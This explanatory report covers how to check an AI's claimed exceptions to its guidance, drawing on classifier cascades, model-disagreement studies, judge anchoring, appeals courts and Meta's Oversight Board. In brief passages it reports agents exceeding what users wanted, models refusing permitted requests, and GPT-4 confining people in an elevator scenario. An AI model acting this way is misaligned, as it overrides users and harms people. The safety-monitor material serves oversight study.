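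Jung and colleagues also tested the cascade on real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. A cascade from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 agreed with them more than 80% of the time on the 79.1% of cases it decided, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of those decisions. When they raised the target for agreement to 85%, the cascade decided only 63.2% of cases. The cases it declined were also harder for people. On average, 82% of human raters sided with the majority in those cases, against 90% in the cases it decided.

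The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them. It mainly requires that the calibration cases resemble the later ones. Jung and colleagues relaxed this a little by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, and the cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time. A new refund policy would be a bigger change, and the shop would need new calibration cases.

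Agreement with people is also a poor measure of a reviewer when errors are rare. If 5% of claims are unfounded, a reviewer that accepts every claim agrees with people 95% of the time, so it would meet a 90% agreement target without catching any unfounded claims. Jung and colleagues didn't face this problem, because in their task neither answer was the better one 95% of the time. The shop should set a separate target for accepted claims, for instance that no more than 1% of them are unfounded. It would also need a calibration set larger than 500 random claims, which would include only about 25 unfounded ones, to estimate with any precision what share of unfounded claims the reviewer catches.

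### Cascades on real traffic

Anthropic has published figures for two cascades. The first is a set of classifiers that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The original version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This classifier was harder to defeat but used about 50% more compute. They then added a smaller model in front of it, which uses about a third as much compute, reads everything and passes on roughly 10% of the traffic. This change, a newer second-stage model and more efficient software together cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage model accounts for a factor of 3 by itself, so adding the first stage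 saved less than the total suggests.

The small model still accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, because it read everything. In the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal values that Claude already computes as it writes. The whole system used less than a fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier, and in a trial on production traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. A shop that rents its AI from a developer can't normally read those internal values, so it would need a small model for its first stage.

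Auto mode is the other cascade, and its task is closer to checking a claimed distinction. Both of its stages use Sonnet 4.6 with almost the same prompt. The first stage answers yes or no immediately and is told to block when in doubt. The second stage reasons through the case only if the first blocks it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real commands from its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

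| | Harmless actions blocked | Excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let through some actions that the first had correctly blocked. It can't catch what the first stage missed, because it reviews only flagged cases. If these rates applied to the 10,000 claimed distinctions, the first stage would flag about 1,275, of which 37% would be unfounded. Both stages together would flag about 450, of which 92% would be unfounded, but unfounded claims getting through would rise from 33 to 85. The rates come from a different task, though, and with only 52 cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

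In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one. A reviewer could misread guiding examples in the same way, by treating one refund for a removed mode as authority for refunds whenever an update changes anything. Anthropic tried to fix the classifier's errors by rewriting its prompt, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

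Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one of the permission prompts they saw with a clearly dangerous command, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. So a cascade that sends people too many cases may get very little review from them.

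Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an unfounded distinction often looks reasonable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

### Disagreement between models

A cascade needs some sign that a case is uncertain, which could be a model's own low confidence or disagreement between models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, studied such disagreement on a large scale. They paired values from a list of 3,307 that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request asked whether an internet company should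 charge poorer communities less. Claude Opus 4 argued for fairness to those communities, and GPT-4.1 emphasised profit.

Zhang and colleagues collected answers to more than 300,000 such requests from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They then had a model score how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. The twelve models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

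They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec, using the majority verdict of Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. The judges found a problem with all five responses in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, about five times the rate. When Zhang and colleagues sorted these scenarios by disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end, a factor of more than 13. The often-quoted "5–13×" therefore refers to scenarios where all five models failed, not to violations in general.

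If five models give very different answers and none complies with the guidance, the guidance may well be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found real contradictions in such cases, for example between assuming that users mean well and withholding risky information. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to send a claimed distinction to a person, and those who write the guidance can also use it to find rules to rewrite. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence: models wrote the scenarios, Claude models did most of the scoring, and models can also disagree because of training differences unrelated to the specification.

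The three judging models often disagreed as well. Across 5,000 responses, any two of them gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of the responses and o3 with 35.5%. In one case, a user wanted their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in youth slang with emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with the Model Spec, which lets a model push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it violated the Spec, because users may ask a model to transform text they supply.

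Both readings are defensible, so a single model's verdict on such a question is weak evidence. These scenarios were deliberately hard, and models would presumably agree more often about ordinary refunds. Even so, the shop could ask a model from another developer about each of the 1,350 flagged claims. If the two models disagreed on 30% of them, people would decide those roughly 400 cases.

### When models agree and are wrong

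Agreement between models can't replace human checks, however. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this a violation, because the Model Spec tells models to present any point of view on request and, in its tobacco example, to help without moral objections. In effect, all five models treated the vaccine request as different from that example. The distinction has some merit, since a tobacco company's business plan can be accurate, while the essay's main claim would be false. But because the models agreed, a check that looks for disagreement would not have brought the question to anyone's attention.

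A judging model can also share a mistake with the model it judges. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts, each written to test one statement in a developer's published guidance. For their main result, they used each developer's model both to answer and to judge, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by its own judgment. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time by this measure, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. For Google, they had to use the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

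In one of their examples, OpenAI's guidance told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. Several models responded to an emergency with instructions for CPR. The judging models marked all of these responses as violations because CPR instructions are specific. Their prompt included examples of good and bad responses, but they still followed the wording of the rule in a way that defeated its purpose. A first reviewer could make the same mistake with the refund. If the only reason stored with past denials is "more than 2 hours of play", it may reject every later claim from anyone who has played longer, whatever the update removed. Recording what the limit is for would make this less likely.

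### Deciding before seeing the first verdict

A second opinion adds less if the reviewer already knows the first. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by having eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. One version of the prompt also told the model that the text was a revision and had previously received a score below 4. The researchers had chosen that score at random, so it contained no information about the text.

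Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Only Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. The prompt also added an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

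Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real data from a company that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. A small model had labelled the messages, and people had established the right labels. When GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that the small model had labelled wrongly, it corrected 21.6% of them when the small model's label was hidden and only 11.3% when it was shown. They then added a wrong label to messages that the small model had labelled correctly. Among the 167 that GPT-4.1 had labelled correctly without seeing any label, it switched to the wrong label in 17 cases (10.2%).

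Telling the model to ignore the earlier verdict gave mixed results. In the messaging test, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy and cut the switches to 4.3%. In a scoring test with GPT-4.1, it didn't reduce the shift, and asking the model to reason step by step made the shift larger. Removing the earlier verdict from the prompt is simpler and more dependable.

Anchoring matters most in the cases that a cascade escalates. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Temkit with twelve models, in which earlier turns in a conversation shifted later judgements most when the model was uncertain. The paper itself varied the outcomes and the facts of stored cases separately, and found that they pushed a model's decision in opposite directions. The reviewer still has to see the shop's three denials, because the shop wants them to influence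 the decision, but shouldn't yet see the AI's conclusion about them.

However, hiding the first verdict doesn't make two models independent. Even when GPT-4.1 hadn't seen the small model's wrong label, it chose the same wrong label for 66% of those 222 messages. The messages were probably difficult, and there were only three labels to choose from, which may explain some of the agreement. Still, the shop shouldn't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both models are wrong. It has to measure that directly, on claims that people have already judged.

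For the refund, the reviewer could work in two steps. It would first read the request, the three denials with their reasons and the update notes, and record whether it would pay. The software would show it the AI's claim only after that, and ask whether anything in the claim changes the decision. The second step is needed because the AI may have noticed a relevant fact that the reviewer missed. If the reviewer switches from denial to refund, the log should contain both answers and the fact that changed the decision. If the reviewer can't identify such a fact, the claim should go to a person.

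## Review by people and by larger panels

When the models can't settle a claim, it goes to a person, who should decide what the guidance should mean, not just repeat the models' check. A model can read the update notes and the three denials in seconds, and people who confirm routine cases all day soon stop reading them closely. The decision needs a person because neither model can commit the shop to an interpretation of its policy. Someone with that authority can decide whether a removed mode justifies a refund after 2 hours of play, and give a reason that also applies to later customers.

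The software should therefore send that person a question instead of the whole file. The question can take the same form as one sent to the guidance authors, including the number of open requests that depend on the answer. If the models disagree only about whether the mode is gone, someone should open the game and check.

### How US appeals courts ration attention

In the US appeals courts, three-judge panels decide nearly all cases, usually from the written briefs without hearing the lawyers. The table uses figures from the U.S. Courts for the year ending September 30, 2025, and covers every federal appeals court except the Federal Circuit.

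| Appeals | Number | Share of all appeals ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ended for any reason | 40,411 | 100% |
| Decided on the merits | 24,318 | 60.2% |
| Decided on the merits after oral argument | 5,798 | 14.3% |
| Decided on the merits en banc | 42 | 0.1% |

Courts vary widely in how often they hear oral argument. The Second Circuit heard it in 50.8% of the cases it decided on the merits, and the Third Circuit in 9.7%.

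Federal appeals courts reversed 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits, according to the U.S. Courts. The rate was 11.5% in civil suits between private parties (excluding prisoners' petitions), 7.5% in criminal cases and 4.3% in bankruptcy. The D.C. Circuit reversed 153 of its 176 criminal appeals, probably because of something unusual about that year's cases. Without them, the national criminal rate would be 5.4%. The official count treats a decision that was partly affirmed and partly reversed as affirmed, so it understates how often appeals courts change at least part of a decision.

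A reversal rate of 7.9% isn't a reliable measure of how often trial judges are wrong, because losing parties choose which decisions to appeal and appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions. Appeals to the shop would be even less representative, because a customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. People who reviewed only appealed cases would find the AI's wrongful denials but miss its wrongful refunds.

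### En banc review

The opinions in the Fourth Circuit's *National Association of Immigration Judges v. Owen* (2025) describe when the full court may rehear a case (en banc). A majority of the active judges must find that rehearing is needed to keep the court's decisions consistent, or that the case raises a question of exceptional importance. Under the federal rules, rehearing en banc is "not favored".

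Most petitions fail without a vote. In *United States v. Myrick* (2025), for example, the Fourth Circuit denied rehearing after no judge requested a poll. In the Ninth Circuit, 730 petitions in 2025 led to 30 votes and 11 grants, according to Shatz's *9th Cir. 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Nationally, the 42 en banc decisions were about one in 580 decisions on the merits. The Ninth and Fifth Circuits made 22 of them, while the First and D.C. Circuits made none.

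The *Owen* case itself depended on a claimed distinction. An association of immigration judges had challenged a policy that required the judges to get approval before speaking in an official capacity. Supreme Court precedent holds that Congress meant employment disputes like this to go through an administrative system instead of the ordinary trial courts. A three-judge panel reasoned that the precedents hadn't addressed what happens if that system stops working as Congress intended. The president had removed members of the board that runs it, so the panel told the trial court to investigate whether the system was still working that way.

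Four judges objected that the panel had disregarded directly applicable precedent for a reason neither side had raised. The full court still voted 9 to 6 against rehearing the case. One of the nine, Judge Wilkinson, also thought the panel was wrong. The vote therefore doesn't show that most of the court accepted the distinction. Likewise, an AI's log should never record "the panel declined to hear this" as approval.

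### The dispute over how often to use it

Wilkinson voted against rehearing because he thinks courts resort to it too readily. He called a court of fifteen judges "a bit of an ungainly beast", in which the judges compete for time and crowd out the lawyers. Such courts often split into several opinions that give later judges little guidance, and he doubts the result is any more correct than the original panel's. Rehearings also make other people wait longer for their first hearing. He warned that almost any judge can find a case "exceptional", and pointed out that the court had held five polls in three months.

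Judge Thacker replied that the practice had become rarer. The court held 17 en banc hearings in the five years to 2025, compared with 55 from 1995 to 1999, and it decides about 3,500 cases a year. Wilkinson answered that the earlier rate may have been too high. Thacker was also counting hearings, while Wilkinson was counting polls, and none of his five polls led to a hearing. Polls also take time, so an organization that wants to know how much time its larger panels take should count the proposals as well as the hearings.

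Thacker's strongest argument is that if the court declines to review a ruling that most of its judges think is wrong, that ruling may remain the law for the whole circuit. Wilkinson would often leave an important question to the Supreme Court, but the Supreme Court may never take the case. The argument applies with more force to an AI, which can repeat a bad reading in thousands of conversations before anyone reconsiders it.

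### When to send a distinction to a panel

The courts' two grounds suggest three reasons to convene a panel when an AI claims that a request differs from its guiding examples. No published system seems to use these criteria, so the examples given here are only suggestions.

| Reason for a panel | Ground in court | What the shop might see |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers decided like cases differently | Conflict between decisions | One approved a refund for the removed mode; another refused one on the same facts |
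| Many requests depend on the answer | Exceptional importance | 200 customers complain about the same update |
| An error would be grave | Exceptional importance | A mistake could injure someone, or nobody could undo it |

Before the shop treats two decisions as a conflict, someone should compare the recorded reasons. If one reviewer refused because the customer had played for 3 hours after the mode disappeared, and the other approved because the customer had stopped playing, the decisions are compatible. Software can find possible conflicts by searching the log for entries with the same stated difference and opposite outcomes. The shop can't rely on customers to point out conflicts, as courts can with losing parties, because customers don't know what the shop told anyone else.

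The shop should also set numerical thresholds in advance, because "many" and "grave" are as open to interpretation as "exceptional". It might require a panel when more than 100 requests in a month depend on the same unsettled question, or when a single decision affects more than $5,000. For an AI that gives medical advice, one case could be enough to require a panel. Suppose an example tells the AI to withhold a dose, but the AI concludes that it can give the dose because this user is a nurse. If that distinction is unfounded, someone could be poisoned, so the AI should withhold the dose until the panel decides.

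A reviewer's belief that a colleague got one refund wrong isn't on the list. The shop can correct a $30 mistake without asking nine people to interpret the policy. Wilkinson likewise wrote that mere disagreement is "seldom sufficient" for rehearing.

A panel may also be unnecessary if the guidance authors can answer the question themselves. It is more useful when they disagree with each other, have no time to hear the arguments, or have too much at stake in the result.

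### What a larger panel buys

Suppose that a question has a right answer and that each reviewer finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three members of a panel are then right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. A majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. For an odd number of reviewers *n*, each right with probability *p*, the probability is the sum of

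C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reviewers from *n*. The Marquis de Condorcet studied this effect in 1785. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Each reviewer is right | Panel of 3 | Panel of 9 | Panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 79% |
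| 40% | 35% | 27% | 21% |

In the top row, going from one reviewer to three reduces mistakes from 20 in 100 to about 10, and going to nine reduces them to 2. The extra six reviewers may be worthwhile for a rule that will govern thousands of requests, but not for a single refund.

The middle row is probably closer to what a panel would face, because the easy cases never reach it. The bottom row shows that a larger panel is more likely to get the answer wrong when most reviewers are inclined to the wrong answer, which could happen if a badly worded rule misleads them.

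### Why shared training shrinks the gain

Real reviewers aren't independent, because people who learned the policy from the same handbook or manager tend to misread it in the same way. Models can share mistakes too, as GPT-4.1 and the smaller model did when they labelled messages.

Suppose each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, but a misleading sentence in the handbook leads all of them to the same wrong answer in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, they err independently, and each is right about 89% of the time. A majority of three is then right in 87% of all cases and a majority of nine in just under 90%. No panel, however large, can do better than 90%, because the same sentence also misleads any reviewers who are added.

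The shop would gain more from adding a different kind of reviewer than from adding another of the same kind. Someone who answers customers' complaints, someone who works on the games and someone from outside the company would probably make different mistakes. They should write down their answers before they discuss the case, just as a second model shouldn't see the first model's verdict. If the panel includes models, they should come from different developers, although that doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent.

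These calculations assume the panel has a right answer to find. Some contested cases have one, for instance when whoever wrote the policy clearly had a rule in mind but worded it badly. In others, the shop has never decided how generous it wants to be, so there is no right answer yet. A vote can still settle such a question and make later decisions consistent, but the 98% figure doesn't apply, and who is on the panel matters more than how many people are on it.

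### Why dissents belong in the record

A bare majority is much weaker evidence than a unanimous panel. If the two answers seemed equally likely before the vote, and independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2) and each vote against it divides them by 4, so the final odds depend only on the margin.

| Vote | Odds that the majority is right | Probability |
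|---|---|---|
| 2–1 or 5–4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3–0 or 6–3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 9–0 | 262,144 to 1 | Over 99.9% |

A 5–4 decision is therefore no more reliable than one reviewer's opinion, and a unanimous panel of three is as reliable as a 6–3 majority of nine. This supports Wilkinson's view that the agreement of three colleagues deserves substantial weight. If a log records only the outcome, readers can't tell how much confidence the decision deserves. The odds for large margins are far too high for real reviewers, who make some of the same mistakes.

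The reasons for a dissent are also useful because they show the people who write the guidance where the policy is weakest. In April 2026, a group of Fourth Circuit judges published a statement with an order denying rehearing in a cocaine case. Law360's *Full 4th Circ. Rejects Sentencing Case, But Concerns Raised* (2026) reports that the judges didn't dissent from the order but urged the court to rethink more than 60 years of precedent on what judges say aloud at sentencing. The statement changed nothing for the defendant, but it gave later lawyers and judges a detailed argument for changing the rule.

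Above the Law quotes a critic's concern that opinions of this kind have no legal force and "might muddy the legal waters". The risk of confusion is greater in an example store, because software that retrieves past cases by similarity could easily fetch a dissent about removed modes and present it as the rule. The shop could avoid this by keeping dissents in the log, where reviewers and guidance authors can read them, and putting only the decision in the example store.

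### How Meta's Oversight Board chooses cases

The Oversight Board is the best-known panel that reviews how a company applies its own written policy. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced the Board in 2018 after years of complaints about the company's moderation, and the Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Its 21 members come from around the world and judge Meta's decisions by the company's policies, values and human rights commitments.

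Users can appeal to the Oversight Board only after exhausting Meta's internal appeals, according to the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). Meta can also refer cases to the Board, which chooses the few it will hear. In 2024, the Board received 558,235 appeals, including 8 referrals from Meta, and made 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Appeals to the Board are only a small share of all disputes. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million internal appeals over content it had removed under its hateful conduct rules.

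The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes several kinds of decision. A standard decision follows an in-depth review and includes recommendations. A summary decision analyses a mistake that Meta conceded after the Board had selected the case. An expedited decision deals with an urgent situation within 30 days. In 2024, the Board issued 32 standard, 31 summary and 2 expedited decisions. So in almost half of its decisions that year, selecting the case was enough to make Meta change its mind.

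In September 2026, Meta's Oversight Board ruled that an AI-made video broke Meta's rule on hateful conduct because it attributed criminal behaviour to refugees as a group. In the video, a Scottish councillor appeared to welcome refugees even if they raped women. Meta had left it up, partly because none of its "trusted partners" had flagged it and it didn't seem to interfere with an election. PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026) reports that the Board also called for nine policy changes and attributed its call for more robust policies on deepfakes to "the majority".

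The Board announced a second decision the same day, about a manipulated video that ridiculed a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education. According to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, Meta had automatically closed both the report and the appeal, and removed the video only after the Board got involved. In any system where software decides which cases people see, even a good panel can't help with a case that was closed before anyone read it, unless someone outside that earlier stage can bring it back.

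### What binds Meta

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision on an individual post unless doing so could break the law. It doesn't have to follow the Board's policy recommendations, but it has committed to answering each one publicly within 60 days.

The Board also issues policy advisory opinions, which give Meta guidance on an issue instead of deciding a single post. One from 2024 concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". Meta had treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous people, and it removed more content for "shaheed" than for any other word. The Board pointed out that the word has many uses and recommended that Meta stop removing it automatically. Meta adopted most of the recommendations, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five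 years. The Board's data team then found a 19.5% rise in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views.

The "shaheed" rule would have been a strong candidate for a panel under the criteria above, because one reading of a policy decided a very large number of cases. A decision about one post would have left the rule in place. Meta's banks of forbidden images are another example. When reviewers wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, software could remove it wherever it reappeared. A wrong entry in an AI's example store could likewise repeat an error across many cases.

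The shop's panel therefore needs more power than the Board has. The panel's decision on removed modes should bind later cases with the same facts until the guidance authors change the policy.

### How much of the Board's advice Meta follows

The share of the Board's recommendations that Meta has followed depends on who is counting and how they define following. In its annual report for 2024, the Board counted 317 recommendations since 2021 and classed 74% of them as implemented, in progress or described by Meta as things it already did. The Board's breakdown as of August 18, 2025 is more informative.

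| Status according to the Board | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility assessment | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

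Published evidence showed full implementation for only 60 of the 317 recommendations, or 19%. The table's rows add up to 315, and the first four make up 77% of that total, so the table and the headline figure evidently use slightly different counts. In its five-year review, from December 2025, the Board went further and claimed that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. That seems too strong unless it again includes work in progress.

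By its own count, Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The report's appendix sorts 89 of them by status: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and 2 with no further updates. The label "complete" can be misleading, because Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* page defines it as full or partial implementation in line with the company's response to the Board.

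That page, which Meta updated on August 7, 2026, lists 24 responses since the start of the year. Meta promised to implement 4 recommendations fully and 11 in part. It was still assessing 3, said it was already doing 4, and rejected 2. One rejected recommendation was for a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. Meta's response to the September 2026 recommendations is due in mid-November.

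The Board's experience suggests that anyone who sets up a panel should decide in advance what would prove that the organization carried out a recommendation. If the shop's policy team replies that it will "clarify the refund policy", nobody can later say whether it did. A recommendation to add the removed-mode refund to the example store by a given date is easy to check.

### The Board's limits

In its five-year review, the Board admits to "frustrations and moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize". The Board depends on Meta for information and writes that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. It once asked Meta to publish data on how accurately the company enforces its rules on violence. The data would have shown whether mistakes in a case about abortion posts were isolated or systematic, but Meta didn't provide them. The Board also hoped that other platforms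 would join it or set up similar bodies, but none has.

Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Dawn in December 2025 that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since Meta's Oversight Board began. He said effective oversight would need to be much bigger and faster, and have the power to change how the platforms work. The Board's limited influence was clear in January 2025, when Meta ended its US fact-checking programme. That April, the Board called the decision hasty but could only recommend that Meta study the replacement.

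This criticism is a fair judgement of moderation as a whole, but no panel could review millions of appeals. A panel's influence has to come from changing the rules, so it matters more that the Board's recommendations are non-binding than that it decides few cases. The Board's remit has at least widened. In June 2026, it issued its first ruling on when Meta may permanently disable an account, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

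Another concern is that Meta funds the body that reviews it. The money goes into a trust, and Meta can't withdraw what it has already committed if it dislikes a decision. But the commitments expire, and in May 2026 Meta extended them only through 2028 (Reuters, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, 2026). The shop's reviewers would have even less protection, because the company that pays the refunds would employ them.

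Several writers want AI companies to build something similar. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel calls for outside oversight of the document that guides Anthropic's model, though she is a member of the Board and might be expected to favour its approach. A proposal reposted on The Living Library would instead have AI labs create an internal court, whose rulings on ambiguous rules would build up into a "synthetic common law" for their models. Its proponents think a court would suit AI far better than the Oversight Board's model. An internal court could work faster and see more of the company's data, but it would need protection like the Board's trust before outsiders could expect it to rule against its employer.

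## Turning contested cases into revised guidance

Suppose the shop's panel decides that customers who played for more than 2 hours before an update removed an advertised mode should get a full refund. That settles the requests before the panel, but when the next customer writes, the AI will still find three denials among its guiding examples, so the people who write the guidance have to decide what to change.

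### The choices after a ruling

| Choice | When it fits | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Add the case as an example | The rule is sound but doesn't show how to treat these facts | Store the refund, with the removed mode as its reason |
| Narrow or withdraw an old example | The old example conflicts with the ruling or was wrong | Change the reason for the banned customer's denial |
| Rewrite the rule | Many requests depend on it, and several rulings agree | Promise refunds in the policy when an update removes an advertised mode |
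| Change nothing | The dispute concerned a fact or is unlikely to recur | The update had only moved the mode to another menu |

Adding an example is the smallest change, but the new example may conflict with an old one. It would contradict the banned customer's denial, for example, if that customer's game had also lost a mode and the shop had recorded excess play as the only reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* notes that a new case can make a consistent collection inconsistent. The guidance authors can avoid this by narrowing the old reason to the combination of excess play and the ban, which keeps the denial as an example about banned players. If they think that customer deserved a refund too, they should withdraw the old example.

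A rewritten rule applies to more requests than an added example does. Customers can read it before they buy, and the AI can apply it even when the software fetches the wrong examples. But it also covers requests the panel never considered, such as one from a customer who enjoyed the removed mode for 300 hours. Collecting examples is probably safer while the rule's writers are still learning which facts matter.

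Sometimes the guidance was clear and the AI misread it. When training makes a model behave inconsistently with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. The shop can likewise correct the AI or revise its policy, but rewriting a policy that was already clear would only make it longer.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI's usual reasons for an update include ambiguities that lead to different behaviour under different reasonable interpretations, which describes contested cases well. OpenAI also withdraws guidance, and the August 2026 revision removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning, according to its release notes.

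### How the change reaches the model

A ruling added to the example store can affect the next request, but an AI that learned its examples in training won't reflect the ruling until it is trained again. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, so its models can lag behind the published text. A reviewer who finds a departure from the Spec during that gap should check whether the model was trained on the new version.

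An organization with a trained model could put the ruling in the prompt until it retrains the model. It should also remove the old denial from the training data, or the model will learn it again.

### Rerunning old cases

Comparing recorded reasons can reveal contradictions, but a language model may still react to a new example in unexpected ways. After each change, the shop should rerun a standing set of old requests and compare the answers. The set should include contested cases with rulings, ordinary approvals and denials, and requests that resemble the new example but should get a different answer. If customers who merely disliked the update start getting refunds, the AI is applying the new example too widely.

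Some answers will change by chance. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, found that a model's decisions on close calls differed from an earlier run 14.7% of the time when nothing had changed. A shop that reran 100 such requests once would see about 15 changed answers even if the new example had no effect. The shop therefore needs to run each request several times before and after adding the example.

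OpenAI's 596 test conversations for the Model Spec are a standing set of this kind, and Guo and Wolfe expect to revise them as the Spec changes. A grader scores each response five times and takes the median, which reduces variation in the grading but not in the model's answers.

The expected answers also go out of date. GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of the test conversations, and Guo and Wolfe expected older models to do somewhat worse because the Spec had changed since those models were trained. After the refund ruling, the shop must correct the expected answers to old requests about removed modes. Otherwise, an AI that follows the ruling will appear to fail.

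When a verdict didn't match a human label while the test set was being built, reviewers looked for an error in the scoring note, the grader's reading of it, or the label. The shop should be just as open to different explanations when an answer changes, because sometimes the old answer was wrong.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

Revising guidance requires knowing which rules cause trouble and whether new wording helps. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for both. They argue that legal systems limit the effects of ambiguous rules through safeguards such as appellate review, and that AI alignment pipelines have no comparable safeguards.

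The main example is Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method. A model criticises and revises its own answers against a randomly chosen principle, then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers train the model on the results. The model has to interpret the principle each time, but no step checks its interpretation or whether the principle applies. Unlike a legislature, the drafters also leave no record of what they intended.

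He et al. illustrate the danger with GPT-4, which they asked to run an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, so GPT-4 shut a couple inside to protect them. In the dialogue printed with the paper, it was still holding them 16 hours later.

OpenAI's process for revising the Spec answers part of this criticism, since it lets people find and fix ambiguous text. But the process can change the rules without reviewing how a model interpreted them in a particular case.

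To measure disagreement, He and colleagues ask several interpreters whether a response complies with a rule and calculate the entropy of their answers. If a share *p* answers yes, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The entropy of a vote is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. For a 3–2 vote, *p* is 0.6, so the entropy is 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971. A 4–1 vote has an entropy of 0.722, so a single dissenter on a panel of five raises it almost three-quarters of the way to its maximum.

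He and colleagues used five open models as judges: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and took 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They screened all the rules on 1,000 of these conversations, then tested the five most disputed rules on the full set.

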